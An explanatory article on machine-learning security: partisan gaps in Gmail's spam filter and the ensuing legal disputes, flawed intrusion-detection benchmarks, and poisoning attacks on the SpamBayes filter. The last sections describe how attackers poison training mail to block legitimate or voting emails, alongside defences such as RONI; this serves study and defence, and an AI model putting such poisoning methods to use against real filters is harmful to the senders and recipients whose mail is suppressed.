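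They left 66 of the accounts untouched to see how the filters behaved without user feedback. In these accounts, Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican mail as spam but only 8.2% of Democratic mail. Outlook marked 95.8% of Democratic mail and 75.4% of Republican mail as spam. Yahoo also marked more Democratic mail than Republican mail, by about 14 percentage points. The age, sex and ethnicity the researchers gave the account holders made no difference.

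Republican and Democratic candidates may write different kinds of email, so Iqbal and colleagues also compared similar messages using propensity score matching, a method for making two groups comparable when their members cannot be assigned at random. For Gmail, they used a statistical model to estimate the probability that a message came from a Republican, given its measurable properties. They then paired each Republican message with a Democratic one that had nearly the same probability, discarded messages without a close match, and compared the two parties' spam rates among the rest. They did this once with ten properties of form, such as length, capital letters and the number of links, and again with the vocabulary of each of six topic groups. The gap in Gmail stayed above 40 percentage points every time.

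In the other 36 accounts, the researchers tested how the filters responded to users. They read every message in some accounts, which had little effect on any service. In others they moved all the mail in the inbox to the spam folder every five days, or moved everything in the spam folder to the inbox. Gmail responded strongly:

| Gmail accounts | Democratic mail marked as spam | Republican mail marked as spam |
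|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| Inbox mail moved to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| Spam moved to inbox | 0% | 5.3% |

The last two rows rest on only four accounts each, but the changes are very large. A Gmail user could almost eliminate the gap by repeatedly moving campaign mail out of spam. Doing the same in Outlook lowered spam rates by only 5 points for Democrats and about 8 for Republicans.

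### The complaint, the lawsuit and the letter

The Republican National Committee (RNC) and two other party committees cited the study in an April 2022 complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), arguing that Gmail's filter amounted to an illegal corporate contribution to Democrats. Google denied this. In *Understanding Gmail’s spam filters*, the company explains that it relies on "machine learning powered by user feedback". Muhammad Shahzad, one of the researchers, also rejected the Republicans' reading. According to MediaPost's *Study Authors Deny GOP Claims Of Gmail Bias Again*, he said the study showed a bias under certain circumstances but nothing to suggest that anyone was deliberately trying to sway elections.

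The FEC dismissed the complaint in January 2023, finding no illegal contribution. Its *First General Counsel’s Report* had recommended dismissal because the FEC's lawyers found Google's claim that it applied the filter neutrally and for commercial reasons credible. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, the commission did accept that the study appeared to show a "disparate impact" on the two parties' mail.

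In October 2022 the RNC sued Google, alleging that Gmail had sent its mail to spam for a short period each month from February to September of that year. A federal court in California dismissed the case, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 16 January 2026 in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026). The appeals court ruled on legal grounds and did not decide whether the filter was biased. Among its reasons were that the RNC was not a Gmail user and had not alleged a continuing threat, since it said the diversions had stopped. The judges also worried that giving Google a duty of care towards senders would discourage useful filtering.

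The dispute had meanwhile moved to WinRed, a Republican fundraising platform. In August 2025 the *New York Post* reported that Gmail was putting warnings on messages with WinRed links but not on those from its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), then warned Google's parent company that partisan filtering could break consumer protection law and lead to an investigation. His letter, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (Ferguson, 2025), relies on press reports and complaints and contains no measurements of its own. It did not announce an investigation, as Axios' *Scoop* (2025) points out.

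Two weeks later, *Google scraps Gmail ‘blacklist’ that labeled GOP fundraiser emails ‘dangerous’* (Barrabi, 2025) reported that Google had stopped using the blacklist that flagged the Republican fundraising mail. A blacklist is a list of senders or links to block, so this part of the dispute may have had little to do with what Gmail's model had learned.

### What could explain the gap

Gmail's model may have penalised Republican messages for their political content, either by design or because it had learned to. Republican campaigns may have sent mail in ways that any filter would penalise. Gmail may also have learned from users who reported Republican mail more often. These explanations can all be partly true.

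There is good evidence about senders, although it dates from 2025. Krebs on Security (2025) interviewed companies that run spamtraps, addresses that exist only to catch unsolicited mail. Nobody signs up for anything with them, so a sender who reaches them has probably bought or harvested a list. One company found that WinRed's mail hit its traps far more often than ActBlue's, and that hits from WinRed rose nearly fourfold in the last week of July 2025. Another said its own data also showed that WinRed was the more aggressive sender. In *GOP Consultants Stop Blaming Others*, the conservative commentator Erickson complains of mail from Republican candidates whose lists he never joined, and blames consultants who abuse their lists.

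Sending habits alone can't explain the 2020 results, however. The same candidates wrote to accounts on all three services, but Outlook and Yahoo filtered Democrats' mail more heavily. If Republicans' sending habits caused the gap in Gmail, then either Gmail gave those habits more weight than Outlook and Yahoo did, or the campaigns treated Gmail addresses differently.

Because the messages were matched, differences in length, layout and common campaign vocabulary probably do not explain most of the gap. But Iqbal and colleagues did not match messages by sender reputation. They reasoned that both parties used large, established mailing companies, which filters would be unlikely to block outright. That omits the reputation of each campaign's own domain, which can suffer when its mail hits spamtraps or attracts complaints. Filters could therefore treat two messages with the same wording differently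 for reasons unrelated to politics.

The effect of user reports is just as hard to isolate. The table shows that Gmail responds to what users do in their own accounts, but no one had given it such feedback in the untouched accounts. Reports could explain the gap there only if Gmail applied other people's complaints to new accounts. Iqbal and colleagues mention this possibility, and Google's description of its system makes it plausible, but the study contains no data on those complaints. Even a count of them would not fully separate the two explanations, because poor sending habits also provoke complaints.

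According to Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter*, the RNC alleged that the diversions stopped once it sued, even though it then sent more mail. If that is true, volume alone can't have caused them. But the case ended before anyone tested the claim against Google's records.

Honest reports can also mislead a model when one group of recipients complains more readily than another. Suppose two campaigns each email 10,000 people, and 500 people on each list do not want the mail. If 40% of those 500 click "Report Spam" on one list and 10% do on the other, the filter receives 200 complaints about one campaign and 50 about the other, although the two are equally unwelcome. The model learns from complaints, which are only a rough guide to what people want. If opponents joined a list just to report its mail, they would be deliberately poisoning the model, as in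 the attack on SpamBayes.

Such an error can also sustain itself, because people seldom open their spam folders. Once the filter starts sending a campaign's mail there, few recipients will see it and mark it "Not Spam". Gmail's filter corrected itself quickly in the experiment because the researchers took every message out of the spam folder, which hardly any real user does.

The filter may have learned much of the gap from complaints and sender reputation. The available evidence is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it or rule out a political preference in the model. Iqbal and colleagues describe a better test, in which candidates from both parties would send identical messages. If the senders also used new domains and comparable lists, any remaining gap would be hard to explain by reputation. Google could test the role of complaints by using its own records to compare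 how often users reported each party's mail when it reached the inbox.

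## Intrusion-detection benchmarks: high scores on flawed data

Researchers who build intrusion detectors rarely have a live network full of labelled attacks to test them on, so they use public collections of recorded traffic. Machine-learning detectors often score above 99% on these benchmarks, but *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) reports that only a fraction of the teams monitoring real networks relied on machine learning in the early 2020s. One reason is that finding attacks is unusually hard for a learning program, and another is that the benchmarks make the task look easy.

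### Sommer and Paxson's five difficulties

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning had succeeded at recommending products and reading printed text but had made little headway in working intrusion detection systems. They were mainly concerned with anomaly detection. A program that reads text is trained on many examples of every letter, and it only has to recognise more of the same. An anomaly detector is trained mostly on normal traffic but has to recognise traffic unlike its training examples, which works only if its model of normal traffic is nearly complete.

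Sommer and Paxson described five difficulties, three of which have changed little. First, a missed intrusion can be a disaster and each false alarm takes up an analyst's time, whereas a shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing. Axelsson's calculation about rare attacks applies to new detectors as much as to old ones. Second, a detector can report that a computer sent ten times its normal traffic last night, but someone still has to find out whether that was a theft or a backup. Sommer and Paxson called this gap between "unusual" and "hostile" the semantic gap. Third, normal traffic varies so much over time and between networks that activity alarming at one company may be routine at another.

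The shortage of training data has changed more. Goldschmidt and Chudá found 89 public datasets, 51 of them collected since 2020. Realistic data remains scarce. Only 17% of the datasets contain normal traffic that is entirely real, because real traffic reveals private information and is hard to label. Most of the others were recorded in laboratories, where computers simulated the work of an office or a factory. *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Liu, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) still describes intrusion data as often limited, outdated or collected in restricted settings.

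Evaluation, the remaining difficulty, has also changed since 2010, when researchers had almost no data to test on. They now have plenty, but a good score is informative only if the benchmark resembles the conditions in which the detector will be used, and few people checked whether it did.

### How four benchmarks were made

KDD Cup 99 began as a data-mining competition. Its organisers used traffic from a 1998 exercise for the US defence research agency DARPA, in which a laboratory simulated an Air Force network and attacked it. The organisers reduced each connection to 41 features. According to *Network Intrusion Detection*, a review criticised the data as early as 2000, and another analysis followed in 2009. Most of the records were duplicates, so a detector could score well by learning a few very common attacks. NSL-KDD, released with the 2009 analysis, omits the duplicates but still relies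 on the same simulated traffic. It has 125,973 training records and 22,544 test records.

The Australian Centre for Cyber Security produced UNSW-NB15 in 2015. Its makers used a commercial machine to generate attack traffic from a library of prepared attacks, and combined this with harmless traffic from a practice network. The commonly used version has 257,673 records, covering nine attack categories and normal traffic.

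The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity built CICIDS2017 to correct the faults of older datasets. Over five days, software agents modelled on real users browsed the web and sent email on a small network, while computers on a separate network attacked it with ready-made tools and some of the institute's own scripts. The program CICFlowMeter then turned the recorded packets into about 2.8 million flows. A flow is a summary of one connection, with measurements such as its duration and the number of packets in each direction.

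### What the audits of CICIDS2017 found

Many researchers took the dataset's quality for granted. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen re-examined the recorded packets and CICFlowMeter's source code, and found that 25.9% of the flows were not connections.

The cause was a misunderstanding of TCP, the protocol that carries most internet connections. When a computer has finished sending, it marks a packet with a FIN flag, and the connection closes only after both sides have done this. CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first FIN and recorded the remaining packets, usually two, as a new flow with the same label as the real one. The dataset therefore contained hundreds of thousands of meaningless fragments, some labelled as harmless and others as attacks.

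The labels had a separate problem. The makers labelled a flow as an attack if it ran between an attacker's computer and a victim's during the scheduled period, without checking what it contained. Many such flows carried no data from the attacker. In the botnet recordings, infected computers tried to reach the machine controlling them and were turned away two times out of three, but each failed attempt still counted as botnet traffic. Engelen and colleagues gave these flows a new label, "attempted". By their counts for each class, about 9,100 flows changed label this way. (Their table gives a total of 447,362, but that is exactly the number of harmless flows lost in the earlier step of merging fragments, so it is probably a slip.)

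They also found that one attack, DoS Hulk, did not work. The tool is supposed to exhaust a web server by holding connections open, but the version in the test bed signalled the server to close them. Hulk accounted for 41% of the attack flows in the original dataset.

To measure the effect of the corrections, Engelen and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on three-quarters of each version and tested it on the rest. For these tests they counted the attempted attacks as harmless. The F1 scores below are again out of 100.

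| Attack | Flows in the original | Flows after correction | F1 on the original | F1 after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 60 | 99 |
| Password guessing on a website | 1,507 | 151 | 77 | 95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 18 | 79 |
| SQL injection | 21 | 12 | 11 | 0 |
| Slowhttptest (denial of service) | 5,499 | 1,742 | 98 | 99 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 99 | 97 |

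Overall accuracy was 99% on both versions. About 80% of the original flows were harmless and most of the rest belonged to a few huge attack classes, so failures on rare attacks hardly affected this figure. A researcher who reported only overall accuracy would not have noticed that the detector missed more than half of the botnet flows. The scores for cross-site scripting and SQL injection are based on very few test flows, with only three for SQL injection after correction.

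Correcting the data mostly raised the scores. A detector can't learn a rule that wrong labels often contradict. Engelen and colleagues take the improvement as support for their corrections, but a high score can also mean that the task has become very easy. In both versions of the botnet data, the random forest used clues that don't have much to do with how a botnet behaves. On the original data, it had learned to look for RST, the flag that abruptly ends or refuses a connection. On the corrected data, one of its important clues was the absence of RST.

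The result for Slowhttptest is more encouraging. This attack ties up a server by sending a request in fragments with long pauses between them. The correction barely changed the random forest's score, but the model began to use the time between packets, which is what a human analyst would look at.

Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, extended the audit to CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a larger successor from the same institute. They had to reverse-engineer the labelling rules. They found many more undocumented errors in the attacks, features and labels of both datasets, and concluded that these cast doubt on the findings of many publications. One of the more mundane faults was a recording with "Copy" in its filename, which holds the previous day's traffic and produces duplicate flows. In *CNS2022 Code*, their instructions for rebuilding the data, they tell users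 to delete it.

### A detector that learns the timetable

Even when every label is right, a dataset can have a more serious problem called shortcut learning. This happens when a program learns to use a clue that predicts the labels in its dataset but has no real connection to what it is supposed to recognise.

Suppose a laboratory runs a password-guessing attack from one computer between two and three o'clock on a Tuesday. The staff label every flow from that computer to the victim during that hour as an attack. A researcher then randomly sets aside a quarter of the rows for testing and trains a model on the rest, using every column in the dataset, including the addresses and times.

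The program looks for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes. It could learn that password guessing produces many short connections with similar contents, but the rule "from this address, between two and three on Tuesday" makes fewer mistakes because the staff used it to assign the labels. The rows set aside for testing come from the same computer and the same hour, so the detector scores 100% and the test does not expose the problem. On a real network, the next attacker will have a different address and come on a different day, and the detector will miss the attack.

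Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, found this kind of shortcut in the published test of CADE, a method for detecting kinds of attack that were not in the training data. CADE's developers trained it on harmless traffic and two attacks from the 2018 dataset, then checked whether it recognised another attack as new. The features included the time of each flow, although each attack in the dataset took place within a short period. Flood and colleagues repeated the test with and without the time, on both the original data and a corrected version. The table gives rounded F1 scores.

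| Attack held back as new | Original data, with time | Original data, without time | Corrected data, with time | Corrected data, without time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH password guessing | 87 | 12 | 50 | 0 |
| DoS Hulk | 100 | 76 | 100 | 100 |
| Infiltration | 100 | 5 | 99 | 100 |

On the original data, CADE lost nearly all its ability to detect two of the three attacks when time information was removed. On the corrected data, removing it made almost no difference to the detection of Hulk or infiltration. Flood and colleagues write that performance was severely degraded in every setup but the original one, which is too strong for those two attacks. Still, the published result depended heavily on a combination of time information and faulty data.

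Removing addresses and times doesn't solve the problem, because other features can also identify the test bed. Goldschmidt and Chudá cite an experiment in which a detector reached 70% to 100% accuracy on popular datasets using only the destination port, the number that identifies which service on a computer a connection is for.

UNSW-NB15 has a less obvious shortcut. Every internet packet carries a "time to live", a counter that stops it from circulating forever, and operating systems start the counter at different values. In the laboratory, the attacked computers ran a different mix of operating systems from those receiving harmless traffic, so the counter helped to reveal which flows were attacks. Flood and colleagues could separate attacks from normal traffic with 98% accuracy using only this counter and the protocol, which means a detector can score well mostly by learning how the laboratory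 set up its machines.

### Faults across seven datasets

Flood and colleagues examined seven datasets and more than 65 types of attack. They grouped similar flows and checked an example from each group against the recorded packets. They found questionable design choices in every dataset, including wrong labels, vague definitions and attacks with almost no variety.

In ToN_IoT, a dataset on internet-connected devices, 55% of the working flows labelled as denial of service were DNS requests, the routine lookups that translate website names into addresses. In several datasets, attackers targeted closed ports, where no service was listening, so the attacks could not begin. Perhaps a detector should still report these failed attempts, but they all look alike, so a random split puts near-copies of the same flow in both the training and the test data.

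A lack of variety in the test data can make a complicated detector look necessary when it isn't. All the denial-of-service attacks in CICIDS2017 requested the same web page, so 97% of the server's replies to them were within 1% of 11,595 bytes, a size that never occurred in the harmless traffic. LUCID, a neural network that reads ten features from each of a connection's packets, scored an F1 of 99.7 on this data. Flood and colleagues got the same score with a random forest that used three simple measurements. LUCID may well be better on more varied traffic, but these attacks are too alike to test that.

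They also re-examined a method meant to help a detector learn a new kind of attack from only 100 examples. On the original UNSW-NB15 data, it reached 88% accuracy, compared with 85% for an ordinary neural network trained for a long time. After they removed some suspicious features, along with flows that appeared in several attack categories, the ordinary network was slightly ahead, at 84.4% to 83.5%. Part of the method's apparent skill with new attacks had come from examples that overlapped with other attack categories.

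Flood and colleagues then reviewed 38 papers that used these datasets, mostly from leading conferences. Only three contained evidence that the researchers had inspected the recorded packets, and none mentioned that some attacks had failed. The reviewers' judgements are partly subjective, since papers seldom state their assumptions about data, but a second reviewer checked a quarter of them.

### Sampling bias and tests that use the future

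Other areas of computer security have these problems too. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common pitfalls, and every paper had at least three. The most common was sampling bias, the use of unrepresentative data, which affected 90% of the papers at least in part. Data snooping, in which a program trains on information it would not have in practice, affected 73%. More than half the papers relied only on laboratory tests.

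One form of data snooping is training a detector on data newer than the data used to test it. Researchers often shuffle a dataset before dividing it into training and test sets. If the data covers several years, the detector may be trained on malware from 2016 and tested on a related sample from 2014. The newer malware makes the older sample easier to detect, but a company using the detector in 2014 would not have had that malware to train it on.

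TESSERACT, a 2019 study by Pendlebury and colleagues, measured the effect on three published malware classifiers using about 129,000 Android apps from a three-year period. Its two main conditions for a fair test were that all the training apps be older than the test apps and that the test set contain a realistic share of malware. Harmless and malicious apps must also come from the same period, because otherwise a classifier can learn to tell old apps from new ones, much as CADE used the clock. The classifiers had published F1 scores as high as 99 but did much worse under these conditions. A shuffled test would also have hidden most of the decline that Kamol and colleagues measured in their classifier trained on apps from 2013.

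Goldschmidt and Chudá found that only 23% of intrusion datasets come with a fixed division into training and test data, so researchers usually make their own. This makes their scores hard to compare, and some of the divisions ignore the time order of the data.

### Old benchmarks and new networks

Researchers have partly moved on from the oldest datasets. Among 45 papers published at leading security conferences between 2020 and 2023, Goldschmidt and Chudá found three that used NSL-KDD and one that used KDD Cup 99. Most researchers had collected at least some of their own data but usually did not share it, so nobody else can audit it. CICIDS2017 was the most popular public dataset, appearing in 29% of the papers, and most of those used the original version with its known errors.

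Other researchers still use the old benchmarks. In *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues (2026) tested a defence against altered attack traffic on NSL-KDD, which simulates a network from 1998, and UNSW-NB15, which contains the time-to-live shortcut. However, the eight detectors they compared scored well below perfect on unaltered NSL-KDD traffic, with F1 scores between 77 and 84. They used the dataset's fixed test set, which is harder than a random sample of the same records because it includes attacks that do not appear in the training set.

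Testing a detector on another network is the most direct way to find out whether it has learned to recognise attacks or only the peculiarities of one laboratory's network. At the start of a connection, each computer sends the other a number indicating how much data it is ready to receive. Flood and colleagues found that a random forest could identify DoS Hulk traffic in the 2018 dataset almost perfectly from this number alone. In CICIDS2017, where the same institute had used the same attack, a random forest relying on that number classified no Hulk flows correctly. A detector with many features might have done better, but two test beds from the same institute probably have more in common than a laboratory network and a hospital network.

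Flood and colleagues recommend building such differences into the test. They generated new denial-of-service traffic under 60 combinations of page size and connection speed, so that researchers could train a detector under some conditions and test it under others. They also suggest checking whether a detector's most important features are plausibly connected to the attack. A security team considering a product can similarly test it on a few weeks of the team's own traffic and on attacks the vendor has not seen.

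### Why a biased sample helps an attacker

In many uses of machine learning, an unrepresentative sample causes errors more or less at random, but in security, attackers look for those errors. If a detector recognises denial of service by replies of about 11,595 bytes, an attacker can evade it by requesting a page of a different size. The attacker doesn't have to know how the detector works, or even that it exists, because any attack that differs from the laboratory's version may get past it.

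An attacker who does investigate has an advantage because the benchmarks are public. Anyone can download CICIDS2017 and see which tools and settings its makers used, and therefore which ones they left out. Flood and colleagues tested a detector trained on ISCX 2012, an older dataset from the same group. It identified attacks on a website almost perfectly, relying mainly on the number of bytes sent and received. Small, undirected changes to those two numbers quickly lowered its score, so an attacker might need to change little to evade it. An attacker can influence both numbers without changing the purpose of the attack, although the experiment only altered figures in a table and sent no traffic.

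It is unclear how far this weakness extends to commercial products. Vendors can train on their customers' traffic, which should be more varied than a laboratory recording, but outsiders can rarely examine that data. Even a very large private sample will contain few examples of attacks that nobody noticed, so a detector trained on it may be weakest against intruders who already hide well.

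## SpamBayes: a filter poisoned through the mail it learns from

An attacker can exploit gaps in training data, and one who can add to the data can also create them. In a study of SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads, nine Berkeley researchers showed that this takes little access. Their paper, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008), explains how an attacker can make the filter block legitimate mail by sending it spam to learn from.

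Developers had been arguing about such attacks for years. In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham, who did much to popularise this kind of filter, argued that spammers could not disguise their mail as legitimate, because the most innocent words in anyone's mail, such as friends' names and terms from work, differ for each recipient and spammers have no way of knowing them. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) notes that companies selling this kind of filter agreed with him, while companies selling other kinds said that poisoning worked. Graham-Cumming, who worked on a similar filter called POPFile, tried an attack himself and had to send 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spam messages delivered. He concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable", and advised users to retrain their filters regularly.

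### From words to a verdict

SpamBayes breaks each message into tokens, which are mostly words, and scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in ham, the usual name for legitimate email. The raw score of a word *w* is:

P(*w*) = *p* / (*p* + *q*)

The letter *p* stands for the share of spam messages in the training data that contain the word, and *q* for the share of ham messages that do. A score of 0 means the word has appeared only in ham, and 1 means it has appeared only in spam.

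A word seen in a single message would always score exactly 0 or 1, which is too confident. SpamBayes therefore pulls each score towards a prior, *x*, the score it assumes for a word it knows nothing about:

f(*w*) = [*s* / (*s* + N(*w*))] × *x* + [N(*w*) / (*s* + N(*w*))] × P(*w*)

Here N(*w*) is the number of training messages that contain the word, and *s* sets the weight of the prior. If *x* is 0.5 and *s* is 1, a word seen in only one message, which is spam, scores 0.75. As a word appears in more messages, the prior affects its score less.

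To judge a new message *E*, the filter ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6 and takes up to 150 of the others, choosing those furthest from 0.5. It combines their scores using Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling the results of independent tests:

I(*E*) = [1 + H(*E*) − S(*E*)] / 2

H(*E*) = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ log f(*w*))

In the second formula, *n* is the number of words used and χ²₂ₙ is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2*n* degrees of freedom. S(*E*) is the same as H(*E*) except that 1 − f(*w*) replaces f(*w*). H is close to 1 when most of the words are typical of spam, and S is close to 1 when most are typical of ham, although the letters suggest the opposite. The result, I(*E*), lies between 0 and 1.

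By default, SpamBayes labels a message ham if it scores up to 0.15, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" if it scores in between. Some email programs put unsure messages in a separate folder and others leave them in the inbox. Nelson and colleagues count an unsure verdict on legitimate mail as nearly as bad as a false positive, because the user has to sort that mail by hand.

### How correctly labelled spam does the damage

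The Berkeley researchers assumed that the attacker can write anything in the body of a message but can't choose the header. They also assumed that the victim always trains the filter on the attacker's messages as spam, which is the correct label. An organisation that retrains on all its incoming mail will include these messages, and so will a careful user who labels mail by hand.

The label causes harm because the filter learns from every word in a spam message, including words that have nothing to do with why it is spam. Suppose an organisation has trained SpamBayes on 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages. An attacker then sends 101 messages, each containing every word that might appear in the organisation's mail, and the filter learns from them as spam. The formula gives these raw scores:

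| Ham messages with the word | Spam messages with the word | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

The words in the top two rows start with the same score, but the rarer one ends up far higher. The common word appears in 500 ham messages, which still outweigh 101 pieces of spam. The rarer word appears in only five ham messages, too few to outweigh the spam, so a word that had appeared only in legitimate mail becomes strong evidence of spam.

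Smoothing offers almost no protection. With *x* at 0.5 and *s* at 1, the score of the word in the bottom row rises from 0.08 to 0.95. The attack adds 101 messages to N(*w*), so the filter gives the prior hardly any weight. A word that had never appeared in training would be affected even more. Its score would rise from 0.5, which the filter ignores, to above 0.99, which would make it one of the first words the filter picks.

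The effect on a whole message depends on how many rare words it contains. Before the attack, a legitimate message with ten scored words, each like the word in either the top or the bottom row, has a score close to 0. If four of the words are rare, the attack raises the score to about 0.62, and the filter marks the message as unsure. If seven are rare, the score rises to about 0.97, and the filter marks it as spam.

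Ordinary business mail contains many rare words, such as the names of customers and projects. Graham had expected these words to protect the people whose mail contained them, because a spammer could not guess them. The attack in this example includes every word, so the attacker does not have to guess.

### The dictionary attack

An attacker cannot send every possible word, so Nelson and colleagues tested two approximations. One was an English dictionary with 98,568 entries, and the other was a list of the 90,000 most common words in Usenet discussion groups. They also simulated the ideal attack, with every word included. They used so many words because adding a word to an attack message never makes the attack weaker. Under the filter's formulas, each word's score depends only on its own counts, and raising any word's score can never lower the score of a message.

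The researchers ran the tests on a public collection of 92,189 messages based on the email of the energy company Enron, with spam added. In the main experiment, they trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and tested it on legitimate mail it had not seen. When attack messages using the Usenet list made up 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. The dictionary did less damage despite being longer, because it lacked the slang and common misspellings that people use in email.

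At that error rate, most users would be better off without the filter. The attacker may want them to switch it off, since they would then see all the spam.

The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests because its messages were so long. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that at 204 attack messages, or about 2% of the training mail, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, and the dictionary attack 7 times as many. The average attack message was more than 300 times as long as the average ordinary one. Even at 1%, the attacker supplied over three times as much text as the original mail contained. A filter that only counts messages would not detect this, but an administrator who sorted the training mail by size would see it immediately.

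### The focused attack

Some attackers want to block only one message. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer junk mail containing words the bid is likely to use, such as the rival's name, products and staff. These messages can be short, and the customer has little reason to suspect anything because the filter still handles other mail normally.

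The researchers simulated this by choosing 20 legitimate messages at random as targets and giving the attacker a fixed probability of guessing each word in a target. They added 300 attack messages to 5,000 ordinary ones, an increase of 6%, although the paper prints 16%. When the attacker guessed 30% of a target's words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. With only 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

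An attacker can succeed with so few correct guesses because the words in the attack messages rose sharply in score, while the target's other words fell only slightly. The percentages are rough because there were only 20 targets, but this imbalance follows from the way SpamBayes counts words, so the attack should not depend much on which messages the researchers picked.

### Testing each message, or moving the thresholds

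Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence they call Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, which tests what a message would do to the filter before allowing the filter to learn from it. It works as follows:

1. Draw a small training set of 20 messages and a validation set of 50 from existing mail.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Compare how many of the 50 messages each filter gets wrong.
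4. Repeat with five different samples and average the results.
5. Discard the new message if it does too much harm.

In a test with 120 ordinary spam messages and seven versions of the dictionary attack, RONI caught every attack message and rejected none of the ordinary spam. Each attack message reduced the number of ham messages the filter recognised by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. An attack with a shorter word list might fall between these two figures, but it would also be weaker.

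RONI could not distinguish the focused attack from ordinary spam. The harm from a dictionary attack shows up in almost any sample of legitimate mail, but the focused attack targets the rival's bid, which has not arrived yet and so cannot be in the validation set. Bursztein's advice to test each new Gmail filter on a fixed collection of known mail has the same limitation.

The researchers' other defence moves the thresholds to compensate for the higher scores an attack causes. If spam and ham scores rise together, spam will still score higher than ham, and a new dividing line may separate them. The defender trains a filter on half the mail, scores the other half, and uses the results to choose two thresholds. The defender sets the lower threshold where spam makes up only 5% or 10% of the messages on the wrong side of it, and the upper threshold where spam makes up 90% or 95% of them.

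With these thresholds, the filter never marked ham as spam during the dictionary attack, and it marked only a moderate amount of it as unsure. But it also marked almost all the spam as unsure, even when attack messages were only 1% of the mail, so a user would still have had to sort the spam by hand.

### The developers' reply

In April 2008 Justin Mason, a developer of the spam filter SpamAssassin, told the SpamBayes mailing list about the paper. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, pointed out that it closely resembled a technical report from 2004 and said he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since. He had written that report with two colleagues at Dalhousie University. As Graham-Cumming recounts, they had added common English words to the spam that a filter learned from. In one test, the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67%.

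Mason's observation is good evidence that dictionary attacks were rare. Spammers probably had little reason to send them, since the sender would do all the work and every other spammer would share the benefit. His observation is much weaker evidence about focused attacks. Those would reach only one organisation and look like ordinary junk, so a developer would be unlikely to hear of them.

Mason also asked how large the attack messages had to be, and suggested limiting the number of words the filter learns from each one. Such a limit would make the attack harder. If the filter learned from only 300 words per message, an attacker would have to spread the 90,000-word Usenet list over 300 messages. Putting every word into 101 pieces of spam would take 30,300 messages instead of 101.

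He thought RONI might also be worth building in. In *interesting paper*, Van Gasse (2008) replied that he already did something similar by instinct when training a filter by hand.

A limit on the number of words would not stop a focused attack, because a short message can hold most of the words in the email it targets. Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz demonstrated this in *Reverse Bayesian poisoning* (2017) on Bogofilter, a free filter that works much like SpamBayes. They tried to suppress mail from Helios, an online voting system that emails each voter a login and password. Anyone who never sees that email can't vote, and Helios does not follow up with people who haven't voted.

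Each attack message had only 115 words, the average length of a real Helios email, and mixed words from the public Helios templates with typical spam vocabulary. After each attack message, the researchers checked how Bogofilter classified 12 genuine emails from four made-up elections. In some cases fewer than 50 attack messages pushed a genuine email's score above 0.99, Bogofilter's default threshold for spam. The experiment assumed that users would mark every attack message as spam, but Bogofilter has an optional setting that retrains it on its own classifications, so the attacker would not have to rely on users.

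Jonker and colleagues suggest that voters add the election's address to a list of trusted senders and that officials announce by text message when the emails have gone out. Both measures would work even if nobody noticed the poisoning.

The researchers avoided testing Gmail because they worried about harming real elections. An attacker could open accounts with a large provider, send them attack messages and report each one as spam. If the provider trained a shared filter on those reports, it might start blocking genuine voting emails for everyone. But the Bogofilter results do not show that this would work. Gmail also considers senders' reputations, so changing the scores of a few words should matter much less.

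### False reports at large mail services

The attacks that large providers describe rely on wrong labels. Spammers take over many email accounts, send spam to them and vote that it is "not spam". If the filter treats these votes as correct, it lets more of the spam through. These attacks therefore have the opposite aim to those on SpamBayes, and the attacker has to control accounts as well as send mail.

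Bursztein's account shows that spammers tried this on Gmail on a large scale, but not how much spam reached users as a result. Yahoo found signs of the same practice earlier. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) quotes a finding that, over four months in 2009, Yahoo Mail users who had never voted "spam" cast 63% of all "not spam" votes. Some of them may have been honest users who only ever retrieved legitimate mail from their spam folders, but it would be odd for such users to cast most of the votes.

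*Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) examined four months of votes at a large webmail provider, probably the same Yahoo data. The researchers looked for groups of accounts that behaved alike and found 1.1 million that spammers might have taken over, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. At that rate, the method would wrongly flag 170,000 of every 100 million honest accounts, so a provider would do better to ignore a flagged account's votes than to close the account.

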